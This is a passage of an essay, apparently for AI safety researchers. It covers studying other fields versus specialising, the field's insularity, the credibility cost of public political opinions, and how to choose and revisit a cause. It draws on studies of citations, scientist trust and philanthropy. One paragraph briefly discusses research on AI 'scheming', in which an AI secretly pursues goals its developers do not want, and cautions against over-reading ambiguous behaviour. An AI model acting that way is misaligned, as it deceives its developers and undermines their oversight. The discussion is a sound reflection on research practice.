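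*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013), which analysed 17.9 million papers, provides the best evidence for breadth. For every pair of journals in each paper's reference list, the study measured whether researchers cited the two together more or less often than chance would predict. It estimated chance by shuffling the citations between papers while keeping the number that each paper gave and received. In 1980, for example, researchers often cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia*, but they cited *Tetrahedron* with *Life Sciences* much less often than chance predicted.

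The team then classified papers in two ways. A paper was conventional if its typical pair of journals was more familiar than the typical pair in most papers. It had an unusual element if researchers cited at least a tenth of its pairs together less often than chance would predict. The table gives the percentage of papers from the 1990s that became hits, meaning they ranked in the top 5% by citations over eight years.

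| | Conventional overall | Less conventional overall |
|---|---|---|
| With an unusual element | 9.11% | 5.33% |
| Without one | 5.82% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers were mostly very conventional but had a small unusual element. Citations peaked for papers that were more conventional than 85 to 95% of the others, with or without an unusual element. Darwin wrote in a similar way, beginning *On the Origin of Species* with what breeders already knew about dogs, cattle and birds.

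This helps explain the pivot penalty. When Hill and colleagues applied Uzzi's measures to their own data, papers with large pivots had plenty of unusual combinations but were much less conventional than other papers. People who move to a new subject bring new ideas but don't know the existing work thoroughly. The two studies support each other less than independent ones would, because Jones co-wrote both and both rely on citations.

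Uzzi's figures also don't show that adding an unusual reference improves a paper, since good researchers may simply notice more connections. Inserting a citation to growth theory into an otherwise ordinary alignment paper wouldn't necessarily raise its chances from 5.82% to 9.11%.

### Publishing, reading and working with other people

People can use another field in at least three ways, and the pivot study measures only one, which is publishing work that draws on unfamiliar sources. Suppose an alignment researcher spends a month reading about economic growth and then writes a paper with the usual references. The pivot is zero, however much the reading helped. Even if the paper has 38 references spread evenly over the researcher's ten usual journals and two to an economics journal, the pivot is only about 0.01. The month of reading takes time away from research, but it shouldn't incur the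 penalty that Hill and colleagues found.

Uzzi's study is more relevant to reading, because an unusual reference suggests that at least one author knew something about another subject. But the reference doesn't show which author knew it, or whether they had known it for 20 years. Papers by three or more people were 37.7% more likely than papers by one person to have an unusual element, and were otherwise just as conventional. A team can include one person who knows economics thoroughly and another who knows alignment thoroughly, so neither has to learn both.

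Teamwork doesn't remove the pivot penalty. Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had more impact, but on both kinds of team, researchers who had moved further from their earlier work still did worse. The study didn't test whether the new co-authors were experts in the new subject, and some may have been as unfamiliar with it as the researcher who had moved. Wang recommends that institutions pair people who change fields with established scholars in the new field. This sounds sensible, but his team hasn't shown how much it helps.

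### Does the speed of a field matter?

Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili compared specialists with generalists in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (2019), using the collapse of the Soviet Union as a natural experiment. Soviet mathematicians had made great progress in some areas of theoretical mathematics, but much of their work had been hard to get in the West. When it suddenly became available, those areas began to advance faster than others. Generalists did better than specialists in the slower-moving areas but worse in the faster-moving ones.

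This is probably because understanding and using a sudden burst of new results takes deep knowledge. In a slower area, specialists may have already tried most of the obvious ideas, so a method from another field is more valuable.

AI safety looks like a fast field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that three months at the frontier was like three years elsewhere. Someone who tests new models for dangerous behaviour could miss important results in a month away, and the mathematicians' experience suggests that this person should specialise.

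But parts of AI safety move at very different speeds. New models arrive every few weeks, while some theoretical problems, such as how an AI could rewrite itself without changing its goals, have been open since before 2013. A theorist may feel great pressure to solve such a problem but see hardly any new results that bear on it, and so may have more to gain from studying another subject.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a more general case for breadth in *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019). He argued that being the best at one thing is very hard, but being the best at some combination of things is much easier. If one person in 100 is good enough at each of three unrelated skills, only one in a million has all three, and that person may find useful problems that nobody else can work on.

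The arithmetic is right, but a combination of skills can be rare without helping someone do research, such as being in the top 1% at alignment, Latin and juggling. If the skills take years to learn, a person with three of them may not know any one well enough to give a paper the conventional grounding that the most successful papers in Uzzi's study had. Wentworth's argument is strongest for general tools such as probability and linear algebra, which someone can learn once and use on many problems.

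### Is AI safety too insular?

AI safety researchers may neglect even the fields closest to their own. According to Transformer, the field left universities for companies and non-profits, where it could move faster. Safety researchers often publish on preprint servers or LessWrong instead of waiting for peer review, and many depend on a small group of funders with ties to effective altruism. (The largest, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is also Transformer's main funder.) In some circles, researchers live with, date and talk online to other members of the same community.

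Transformer gives an example of how a narrow focus might hold research back. Many newcomers to AI safety work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Some researchers in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, complain that these newcomers ignore its conferences and keep reinventing its methods. Spending an afternoon reading the older literature could save a team months of work.

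The other example is research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. Some researchers compared this work with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. They warned that a small community of people who already expect AI to go rogue could read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as the ape researchers had. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better experiments. The useful outside knowledge in this case comes from psychology and the history of science, which few people would think of as alignment subjects.

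Neither example shows how much insularity harms research overall. Transformer relied on interviews and published complaints, and nobody has compared the results of insular and outward-looking safety teams. Academia also has its own failings, such as reviewers handing papers to ChatGPT. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. The field might not exist if safety researchers had waited for their approval.

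Wider reading would solve only part of the problem. Someone can know a lot about psychology and still discuss ideas only with the same few friends. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. These researchers would need to send their work to people who don't share their assumptions, which takes less time than learning a new field but may be less pleasant.

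### Which subjects help, and is growth economics one of them?

Other subjects have contributed to AI before. For example, neuroscientists and psychologists helped introduce the first artificial neural networks. But this example was chosen in hindsight, so it gives a researcher little help in choosing which of a hundred subjects to study next.

A subject is more likely to help if it addresses a problem the researcher already has. Someone who designs tests for deception can use what psychologists know about biased observers. Someone who trains models to follow instructions might learn from the economics of incentives, which covers how employers can get good work from people who have different aims and whose work they can't fully monitor.

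Growth economics is much less useful for interpretability research, because an estimate of next year's growth doesn't help a researcher work out what a model is doing. It is more useful to people who forecast AI, because they need to know what happens when companies use AI systems to do research.

For example, Jones developed his theory to explain why productivity growth did not speed up during the 20th century, although far more people were doing research. If the main cause is that every person starts with little knowledge and learns slowly, AI systems might escape it, since a developer can copy a trained system but not a trained scientist. If the main cause is instead that the easiest discoveries are running out, AI systems will face the same shortage. Automated research could speed up much more under the first explanation than under the second, and a forecaster who has never heard of either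 may assume one of them without noticing.

Even this forecaster doesn't need to publish in growth economics. They could read a few papers and ask an economist to check the conclusions, as Ballantyne advises people working outside their field to do. An organisation that needs a lot of this work could hire an economist. Hill and colleagues similarly suggest that companies recruit people who already know a subject instead of expecting existing staff to change direction.

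## Does speaking publicly on other causes cost AI safety support?

The 2026 essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, by a LessWrong author, argues that public figures in AI safety should keep their opinions on unrelated causes to themselves, because posting them loses support for the mission without advancing it.

### The astronomer and the zoning tweets

In the essay, an astronomer warns Congress that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035, but also tweets often about zoning reform. The author thinks the tweets will lead people to see the asteroid as one more political cause rather than an emergency that should unite everyone.

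The argument leaves room for politics, which people can't avoid if they want governments to regulate computing power, license AI developers and sign treaties. This politics is "load-bearing" because the mission depends on it, whereas opinions on the Middle East, immigration, feminism or whether San Francisco should build more housing are "hobby" politics.

The essay claims that hobby politics loses allies. A conservative who might have supported limits on AI reads a researcher's posts about immigration, dislikes them and stops listening. The author compares this to a tax on credibility that the whole movement shares, because it also hurts researchers who have never mentioned immigration. The essay also claims that hobby politics makes the alarm look insincere, just as people might doubt that an astronomer really believes an asteroid is coming if she has attention to spare for zoning.

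Speaking publicly on other causes could make a researcher look distracted from AI safety or alienate part of their audience, and either could happen without the other. A researcher whose views on zoning offend nobody might still look distracted. One furious post about an election might lose a researcher half their audience, even if nobody doubts their fear of AI.

The author's main evidence is the history of climate change. Campaigners talked about protecting the planet for everyone's children, but climate change still became a partisan issue in the United States. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades and billions of dollars presenting climate action as a left-wing hobby. The remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, already appealed more to the left. Climate activists then took positions on many other causes, which confirmed some conservatives' suspicion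 that climate action was part of a package they didn't want.

This history can't show how much the activists' other opinions mattered. The money and the remedies might have been enough to divide the parties even if every activist had talked only about carbon.

To keep AI safety from going the same way, the author proposes three rules. Organisations should not endorse candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and should take no institutional position on other issues. People in more public roles should say less about their other causes. The movement should deliberately recruit champions on both the left and the right.

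### What did readers object to?

One reader thought AI safety had suffered from avoiding the left, which the reader believed already wanted to regulate AI and not help build it. The reader argued that people worried about safety would have learned to distrust the profit motive if they had belonged to the left, but that many instead joined AI companies to work on alignment and ended up helping those companies race.

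The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, so an alliance would join people who disagree on the most basic point, whether AI works well enough to be worth worrying about. The reader named two left-wing writers who have said that AI could destroy humanity, though someone else thought both were exaggerating for effect in complaints about culture. The author also listed Republicans who have expressed serious concern about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis, and pointed out that their party would hold power until at least 2028. Anyone who expects transformative AI before then needs some Republican support.

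Both of them assume that public positions attract some people and repel others. They disagree about which people AI safety needs most.

Other readers challenged the distinction between politics that the mission depends on and politics pursued as a hobby. One expected AI to kill everyone by first making a few people extremely powerful, and complained that some safety proposals would leave AI in those people's hands. For someone with this view, arguing about concentrated power is part of the mission. Another wrote that many people in AI safety believe the causes the author separates are symptoms of one underlying problem, such as the world's failure to coordinate, and cited the AI researcher Richard Ngo's political writing as an example.

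The argument about power is stronger than the argument about root causes. Someone who fears an AI-assisted dictatorship will want different licensing rules from someone who fears only an AI that escapes human control, so opinions about power affect what people ask governments to do about AI. But if every failure of coordination counts as part of the mission, so does almost every political opinion. A researcher could ask whether changing their mind about another issue would change any of their demands about AI, which it wouldn't for most opinions on San Francisco's housing.

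Another objection was that the climate story is too simple. One reader said that almost half of the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action, and thought AI safety was more likely to divide nationalists from internationalists than left from right. This is a useful warning against treating American politics as universal, but it doesn't help much with the author's immediate problem of keeping Republican support in Washington.

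### What happens when scientists take sides?

Nobody in the discussion had measured how much support people lose by voicing political opinions, but researchers have measured this for scientists. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for US president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect on 4,260 American adults the following summer. A randomly chosen half read a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

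Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less. Their rating of how well informed it was fell by 0.85 standard deviations, which in a bell-shaped distribution would move someone from the middle to about the 20th percentile. Their rating of its impartiality fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Zhang also offered everyone articles from several sources about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who hadn't.

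*Nature* gained very little from endorsing Biden. His supporters thought the journal slightly better informed, by 0.11 standard deviations, but no more impartial. The endorsement had no clear effect on what people thought of Biden or Trump, even on the pandemic and science, its main subjects.

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main finding. But Zhang ran only one experiment and didn't follow the participants to see how long the distrust lasted. The endorsement damaged trust two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. An organisation with a reputation for neutrality may therefore have the most to lose from its first endorsement.

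These results support the essay's rule against endorsements but count against its exception for endorsements about AI safety. *Nature* endorsed Biden largely because of his approach to science, its own subject, and still lost the trust of his opponents. A campaign group might gain more from an endorsement than a journal does, because a grateful politician can introduce a bill, but it would need to weigh that against losing access to politicians on the other side.

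Most hobby politics comes from individuals, so a closer test is *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2025), which showed 1,704 Americans five invented scientists. Each scientist had a Twitter biography and a real tweet that suggested a political position. The scientists' sex, field, seniority and university varied at random. Participants rated each scientist's credibility from 0 to 10.

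| Scientist's apparent politics | All participants | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | Little change | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | Little change | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

The percentages compare each scientist's credibility with that of a politically neutral one. Participants were also less willing to read an opinion piece by a scientist whose politics were visible. A second sample of 2,000 people gave almost the same results.

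For someone trying to win support from both parties, the opposing party's reaction matters more than the average reaction. A strongly Democratic researcher loses 11% of their credibility overall, but 26% among Republicans. An American AI safety researcher who lives among Democrats may never notice this loss, because the people they talk to don't mind.

Alabrese and colleagues also asked 135 journalists, mostly liberal, to rate similar profiles. The journalists were 40% less willing to feature an opinion piece by a strong Republican than one by a neutral scientist. For a strong Democrat, the difference was 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. A conservative who speaks for AI safety may therefore be hurt more by open partisanship than a liberal, which is unfortunate because the movement needs more conservatives.

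The team also told 128 scientists that people rated their trust in politically silent scientists at an average of 7.2 out of 10, and asked them to guess the rating for scientists who express political opinions. The scientists predicted a 30% fall. The experiments had found an average fall of about 17%, which would leave 6.0. Researchers who keep quiet because they expect a severe loss of trust may be overestimating it.

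A fall in trust from 7.2 to 6.0 could be worth accepting if wide-ranging opinions brought in enough extra readers. A researcher whom 60,000 people trust at 6.0 may do more for AI safety than one whom 20,000 trust at 7.2. But people who follow a researcher for their politics probably agree with them already, and the essay's concern is with everyone else.

### Is it safer to stick to one's own subject?

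The essay assumes that load-bearing politics is worth its drawbacks and that hobby politics isn't. A reader might infer that the public forgives scientists for taking positions on their own subject. The best evidence for that is an experiment that John Kotcher and colleagues ran in 2014 and published in 2017, which a co-author described in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public’s trust*.

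The team showed a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given (Pacific Standard, *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*). In some versions of the post, Wilson only described new evidence on climate change. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action in general, or argued for lower emissions from coal-fired power stations. None of these noticeably reduced his credibility or that of scientists as a group. Only the version in which he called for more nuclear power stations harmed his credibility.

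Nuclear power was as relevant to Wilson's subject as coal was, so staying on topic didn't protect him when his proposal was controversial. Participants rated all his statements as more scientific than political, and none of the statements mentioned a party. The experiment therefore can't show what would have happened if Wilson had attacked a presidential candidate over the climate.

Alabrese and colleagues found more direct evidence that a tweet's subject matters less than its politics. They assigned each scientist's field at random, so some scientists appeared to be tweeting about their own field, such as a medical researcher tweeting about medicine. Participants found these apparent experts no more credible than the others. The team hadn't designed the experiment to test expertise, so they might have missed a small advantage.

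In a separate test, participants saw tweets by an economist about new research, either on economic theory or on how certain policies harm migrants' health. Republicans found the economist 12% less credible when the research was about migrants' health, even though it was within economics. When the economist's biography also included the words "advocate for equality", credibility fell by another 5%.

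In this example, the economist's professional work did more than twice as much damage as the personal slogan. Similarly, an AI safety campaigner who asks Congress to stop companies from training larger models could lose more conservative support through that demand than through an occasional post about housing. This doesn't make the post a good idea, because the campaigner can easily leave it out but has to make the demand.

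It does suggest that people who want to protect AI safety's reputation should think at least as carefully about how they present the mission itself as about whether to speak on other causes. Wilson might have kept his credibility if he had talked about clean power in general and not mentioned nuclear stations. Similarly, a campaigner can ask for independent testing of powerful models before asking for a ban, if testing would help.

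A disclaimer probably wouldn't solve the problem either. Gerken's rule that experts should say when they are speaking outside their field helps an audience decide how much to rely on a claim. But a Republican who dislikes a researcher's view on immigration will still dislike it after learning that the researcher isn't an expert on the subject.

### Does spare attention make a warning look insincere?

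Experiments on political scientists, journals and economists provide little evidence about the essay's other claim, because a person can distrust someone's politics without doubting their sincerity. Zhang came closest to testing whether a warning becomes less convincing. After the endorsement message, participants read a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, saying that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement were about as likely to believe this as those who didn't. But most of them had presumably made up their minds about climate change years earlier, and fewer people have a settled opinion on AI.

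Readers of the essay gave examples instead. One compared the climate activist Greta Thunberg with Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement. Thunberg once described climate change as something close to an existential threat and changed her own life to match, but this reader thought she had since dropped the subject for others, and found that troubling. Stallman posts about climate change almost every day, along with foreign politics, child development and petty disputes over terminology. The reader never doubted that Stallman was serious about the climate. Stallman seemed to have done what he could about it and to be using the rest of his time on other things that mattered.

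The author replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own cause by communicating badly. He thought Stallman fit a pattern he had seen in AI safety, in which people who are good at technical questions conclude that they are good at everything and can get away with being annoying. That may be right, but it concerns losing allies, so Stallman is still a counterexample to the claim about sincerity.

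How much an off-topic post suggests insincerity should depend on how often sincere people write such posts. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a researcher believes their own warning about AI. If half of sincere researchers and 60% of insincere ones post about other political issues, seeing such a post should lower the estimate only to 56%. If just 10% of sincere researchers do, the estimate should fall to 20%.

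The first case seems more likely. Alabrese and colleagues found that 44% of almost 98,000 US academics on Twitter took a side at least once on abortion, climate, immigration, redistribution or racial equality between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of other American users. People who know how academics behave online will learn very little about a researcher from one more opinion. But people outside universities may compare the researcher with their own friends, who mostly don't post about politics.

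People also readily accept that someone can be serious about their work and have other interests. Few patients would suspect an oncologist of not caring about cancer because she coaches a football team. The astronomer's case feels different partly because the asteroid has a date, and partly because she tweets so much. An AI researcher who says there are three years left to prevent extinction, then spends an afternoon arguing about bicycle lanes, invites the same suspicion. A researcher who expects the danger to last for decades can more easily justify spending time on other causes.

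### Can a second cause win support?

Some climate campaigners have deliberately combined their cause with others. The Green New Deal, for instance, paired emissions cuts with measures to reduce economic and racial inequality. If the essay's account of climate change is right, combining these causes should have been a mistake.

Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, found otherwise. According to an abstract that Auburn University reproduced, they ran two experiments in which a representative sample of 2,476 Americans judged packages drawn from 40 climate, social and economic policies. The packages varied, so the team could estimate each policy's effect on support. Affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage and a job guarantee each made climate packages more popular, especially among people of colour.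 According to Climate Advocacy Lab's summary, support was 6 to 14 percentage points higher for packages with a job guarantee, retraining for fossil fuel workers or unionised jobs in clean energy.

A later experiment had less encouraging results. UC Santa Barbara's *Climate change policies lose popularity when combined with pausing regulations* describes a study that asked 2,521 American adults about four climate policies. Some saw a climate policy on its own, while others saw it with a second measure taken from real laws or proposals. Support fell when the second measure was a social justice policy, such as race and gender quotas for infrastructure contracts, or a pause in new environmental regulations, which might have been expected to please conservatives.

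The two studies are compatible, since a job guarantee and a quota are very different additions. A second policy seems to help when it offers many people something they want, and to hurt when it is less popular than the first. So the essay's title is too sweeping for campaigns, which can test a combination before adopting it.

Even a popular combination of causes can make an issue more partisan. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a law on AI, and adding a job guarantee changes these figures to 92% and 28%. With equal numbers in each party, average support rises from 55% to 60%, but the gap between the parties grows from 50 points to 64. This would help campaigners who need a simple majority in a referendum, but not those who need the votes of Republican senators.

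These experiments also don't justify the astronomer's tweets about zoning. A law that combines AI regulation with help for workers who lose their jobs gives those workers a reason to support it, but her tweets offer supporters of zoning reform nothing in return for supporting her asteroid programme. Most hobby politics is like this, because the people who do it aren't trying to build a coalition.

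A very narrow message can also limit support. Transformer argues that hedged demands, such as asking AI companies to promise a pause if all their competitors pause too, can attract only a limited number of people to a protest. Job losses and harm to children are closer to most people's lives. If talking about these issues helped pass laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, AI safety groups could take them up for that reason without taking positions on the Middle East.

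### Does one alarm drown out another?

The essay treats public attention as something a second cause uses up. Critics have made the same complaint about AI safety. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter attracted over 30,000 signatures, but it also angered researchers who study AI's current harms, such as biased decisions about jobs and credit. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that these critics thought talk of extinction drew money and regulators' attention away from people AI was already hurting.

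Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

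If worry about one AI problem doesn't displace worry about another, a post about housing may not displace worry about AI either, but this is only an analogy. Hoes and Gilardi asked people about their concerns soon after they read a few headlines, and nothing forced them to choose between those concerns. A legislator with time for one technology bill this year must choose, as must a newspaper editor with room for one opinion piece. The critics' complaint about regulators and funders could be correct even if the public can worry about several things at once.

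Bristow and colleagues worry more about people sorting themselves into two camps, so that a person's opinion on one issue predicts the rest. They recommend more "surprising validators", people who agree with one group on some issues and another group on others, because such people help each group understand the other. A conservative who supports AI regulation could do this for other conservatives. The results from Alabrese and colleagues are consistent with this, since Republicans were 12% more willing to read a moderate Republican than a neutral scientist.

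But conservatives must know that the person is one of them, which is hard to tell if the person has followed the essay's second rule and never mentioned another issue. The third rule, recruiting champions on both sides, therefore needs some people whose politics are public. Politicians are the obvious choice because their party is already known. A technical researcher can leave the partisan work to them and lose very little.

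### How far does the damage spread?

If reputation is a shared account, as the essay suggests, researchers have reason to care about their colleagues' hobby politics. A researcher who enjoys arguing about immigration could then damage the reputations of colleagues who get nothing from the argument, as well as their own.

Zhang found that the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists to be informed by 0.13 standard deviations and to be impartial by 0.16, roughly 15% and 25% of the falls for *Nature* itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues found weaker evidence for this effect than for Zhang's other findings. *Nature* is also one of the most famous scientific journals, so people may treat it as representing science in a way that no single researcher does.

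After showing people the political economist, Alabrese and colleagues asked them about scientists in general and saw a similar but smaller pattern. In Kotcher's experiment, Wilson's posts did not noticeably harm scientists as a group. If a quarter of the damage spread, a researcher who lost 17% of their credibility would reduce their colleagues' credibility by about 4%. That is modest for one person, but less so if dozens of well-known researchers speak publicly on other causes, as the essay's author believes they do.

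None of these experiments involved AI safety, which could lose support more easily than science as a whole. Most people have met doctors and science teachers, and have many reasons to trust or distrust scientists. They may know of only two or three people who warn about AI, so one person's opinions could affect how they see the whole subject. But many people who hear the warnings don't know that AI safety is a movement, and wouldn't blame one member for another's tweets.

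In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That makes the author's claim that AI safety is starting to look left-wing less plausible as a description of voters, although it may be true of politicians and commentators. People in both parties could also share this concern and still disagree about whether to limit the most powerful systems.

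A fairly cheap experiment could test both of the essay's claims. Participants would read an AI researcher's warning along with some of the researcher's other posts, randomly assigned to be about AI alone, chess, zoning or a partisan dispute. They would then say whether they thought the researcher believed the warning, how worried they were, whether they supported a particular law, and how much they trusted other people who warn about AI. If the chess posts did as much harm as the partisan ones, the problem would be that the researcher seemed to have attention to spare. If only the partisan posts did harm, the astronomer could keep tweeting about zoning in any city where it isn't a partisan issue.

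## What claims do other causes keep on someone who has chosen one?

A researcher who never posts about zoning, growth or malaria may still have reasons to take them seriously. AI safety might not be the best cause for this person. Even if it is, people who work on other causes sometimes ask for help that would take almost no time or effort, and having chosen a mission doesn't obviously excuse the researcher from giving it.

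### Does AI make other causes pointless?

People who say that only AI matters can mean two things. Some think AI will soon make other work worthless. Others accept that the work is worthwhile but think AI safety matters more. An argument against one view often doesn't refute the other.

The usual argument that AI undercuts the claims of other causes is that either AI goes well and solves the other problems better than people could, or it goes badly and everyone dies.

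Even if AI cures malaria in five years, bed nets will have kept many children alive in the meantime. More intelligence also may not remove every obstacle. HIV drugs work very well, but people still die when governments stop paying to deliver them. An AI that faithfully serves its owners could make factory farming cheaper, and therefore larger.

The pessimistic half of the dilemma is also weaker than it seems. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. On that estimate, work that pays off only if humanity survives loses about a tenth of its expected value. If the chance is 50%, the loss is large, but the work still keeps half its expected value.

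Some people argue that AI will change the world so unpredictably that anyone working on another cause should save their resources and wait. Bertrand Russell made a similar prediction about nuclear weapons in 1951, when he wrote that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy still mattered. A cause that stops work to wait for AI may also lose its experts. If the future is that unpredictable, much of today's AI safety research could prove useless too.

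So it makes more sense to judge projects one at a time. AI in 2035 will take away little of the good a charity does by saving lives this year. A campaign against factory farming will face opponents who also have AI, whereas no industry opposes work against malaria. AI makes some work more valuable. Restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons does a little good while hardly anyone knows how to use them, but much more once AI can explain how.

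None of this affects the claim that AI safety matters more than other causes. If an hour of safety research does 20 units of good and an hour of work on malaria does 5, it hardly matters whether AI reduces the 5 to 4. Longtermists, who think most of what matters lies in the far future, argue directly for the 20 on the grounds that AI may determine both whether humanity survives and how good its future is. Some of them conclude that nearly everyone who shares their values should work on AI, including psychologists, writers and biologists.

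Ord thought AI about three times as likely as biological threats to cause an existential catastrophe. If both risks were equally easy to reduce, a biologist should move to AI safety if they would be half as effective there, but stay if they would be only a quarter as effective. Differences of that size between people are common. Some longtermists think Ord greatly overestimated the biological risk because killing everyone is very hard, which would favour moving. Others point out that a pandemic or nuclear war could change who builds powerful AI and how carefully they do it.

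The comparison also depends on which AI project the biologist would join. People who feared AI helped found some of the companies now racing to build it, so a project with the right aim can still do harm.

### How 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In 2019 a user called EarlyVelcro asked, in *Does 80,000 Hours focus too much on AI risk?*, whether it should recommend one cause above all others. They thought that powerful AI might be many decades away, that more than 99.9% of people could not do useful safety research, and that some leading researchers already expected AI to be safe by default.

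One of those researchers replied that his estimate of a 90% chance of safety left a 10% chance of catastrophe, which was worth reducing. Staff at 80,000 Hours pointed out that only two of their nine priority career paths were directly about AI safety. One staff member expected AI to make up a smaller share of their material over the next few years.

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the world get safely through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Its staff thought that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that people could still influence it before governments settled the rules, and that they were too few to cover AI well alongside everything else.

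They decided which work on other causes to keep by how much it would take away from their work on AI. Adding a global health job to their job board hardly interferes with listing AI jobs, so they kept adding them, with a higher bar. A new article on global health takes a writer away from AI, so they mostly stopped writing them. They admitted that this was a bet and that it would leave other causes more neglected. They still thought that some people trying to do the most good should work on something other than AI.

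A newcomer to effective altruism wrote, in *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, that the pivot might be justified but that the lack of transparency and outside input was worrying. Many people had relied on 80,000 Hours to compare causes for them, and an adviser who has already chosen a cause is less able to compare them.

The announcement by 80,000 Hours originally referred to "AGI by 2030". After January 2026 the staff changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that they now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they gave neither period more than a 50% chance. A delay of a few years probably shouldn't reverse the strategy, since it gives safety work more time to help. But if supporters keep the plan after each small delay, they may never notice that the delays have added up to a large one.

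### Why can a large funder spread its bets?

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had far more money to allocate among causes than any individual has. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he explained why he didn't just pick the best cause. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving.

For example, he estimated that a charity that distributes bed nets could save a year of human life for about $100, while campaigns against cages could improve the lives of 200 hens for $1. If each hen's life is 25% better for two years, that is worth 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's will think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values the human year 100 times as much will still think they do 100 times as much good, and someone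 who thinks chickens don't matter will see no value in them at all. These people disagree about how much a hen's life matters, which more research on cages won't settle.

Large funders run out of excellent projects. Karnofsky guessed that in some causes, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, each with good uses for one unit of money. That money would do 5 units of good in the best worldview and 1 in each of the others.

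| | All ten units in the best | One unit in each |
|---|---|---|
| Returns diminish, as Karnofsky guessed | 10 | 14 |
| Returns stay constant | 50 | 14 |

The top row describes a foundation that can exhaust the best opportunities in a field. The bottom row better fits a single researcher, who resembles Landsburg's small donor. Karnofsky likewise didn't think diversification made sense for an individual giving $100, or even $100,000, a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the rest. *Worldview Diversification*, a more recent statement by the funder Coefficient Giving, also says that smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

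Karnofsky also offered a moral argument. If people with different values had to agree on how to use money before knowing which of them would become rich, they might agree that anyone who ended up with a vast fortune should share some of it among the others' causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, a rich person who keeps a tenth for their favourite cause still does half the good they could have done there, while the other causes gain a great deal. A researcher on an ordinary salary doesn't have such a fortune to share.

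How much breadth suits someone also depends on their job. In a recorded *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky said that his own job was explicitly to be broad, because he advised a philanthropist who needed to know about many options. He thought working only on the most promising option might be a good job for many other people.

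Yudkowsky said in the same conversation that he divided his effort between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught people to reason better. He saw the centre's work as a way to prepare for strange emergencies that nobody had predicted. When MIRI's fundraiser went better than the centre's, he told people that the next dollar would do more good at the centre. He was no less worried about AI than before, but he was applying Landsburg's test to sums large enough that a successful fundraiser could change where the next dollar should go.

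### When should someone reopen the choice?

Arden Koehler, commenting on the change at 80,000 Hours, thought it would be hard for people to stay open to changing their minds about how to improve the world while pursuing their chosen means with enough focus to be effective. Koehler called this challenge "fairly central" to effective altruism. People could waste a career if they never reconsider their cause, but they will get little done if they do so every month.

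The right interval depends on how long a review takes and how much a late discovery would cost. Take a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year and needs 40 hours to compare causes properly. Each year there is a 5% chance that another cause becomes 50% more valuable for them than AI safety, and they won't notice until the next review. Every year of delay then costs the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work. Since the change will come, on average, halfway between reviews, the expected yearly loss with a review every *T* years is:

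Hours lost per year = 40/*T* + 25*T*

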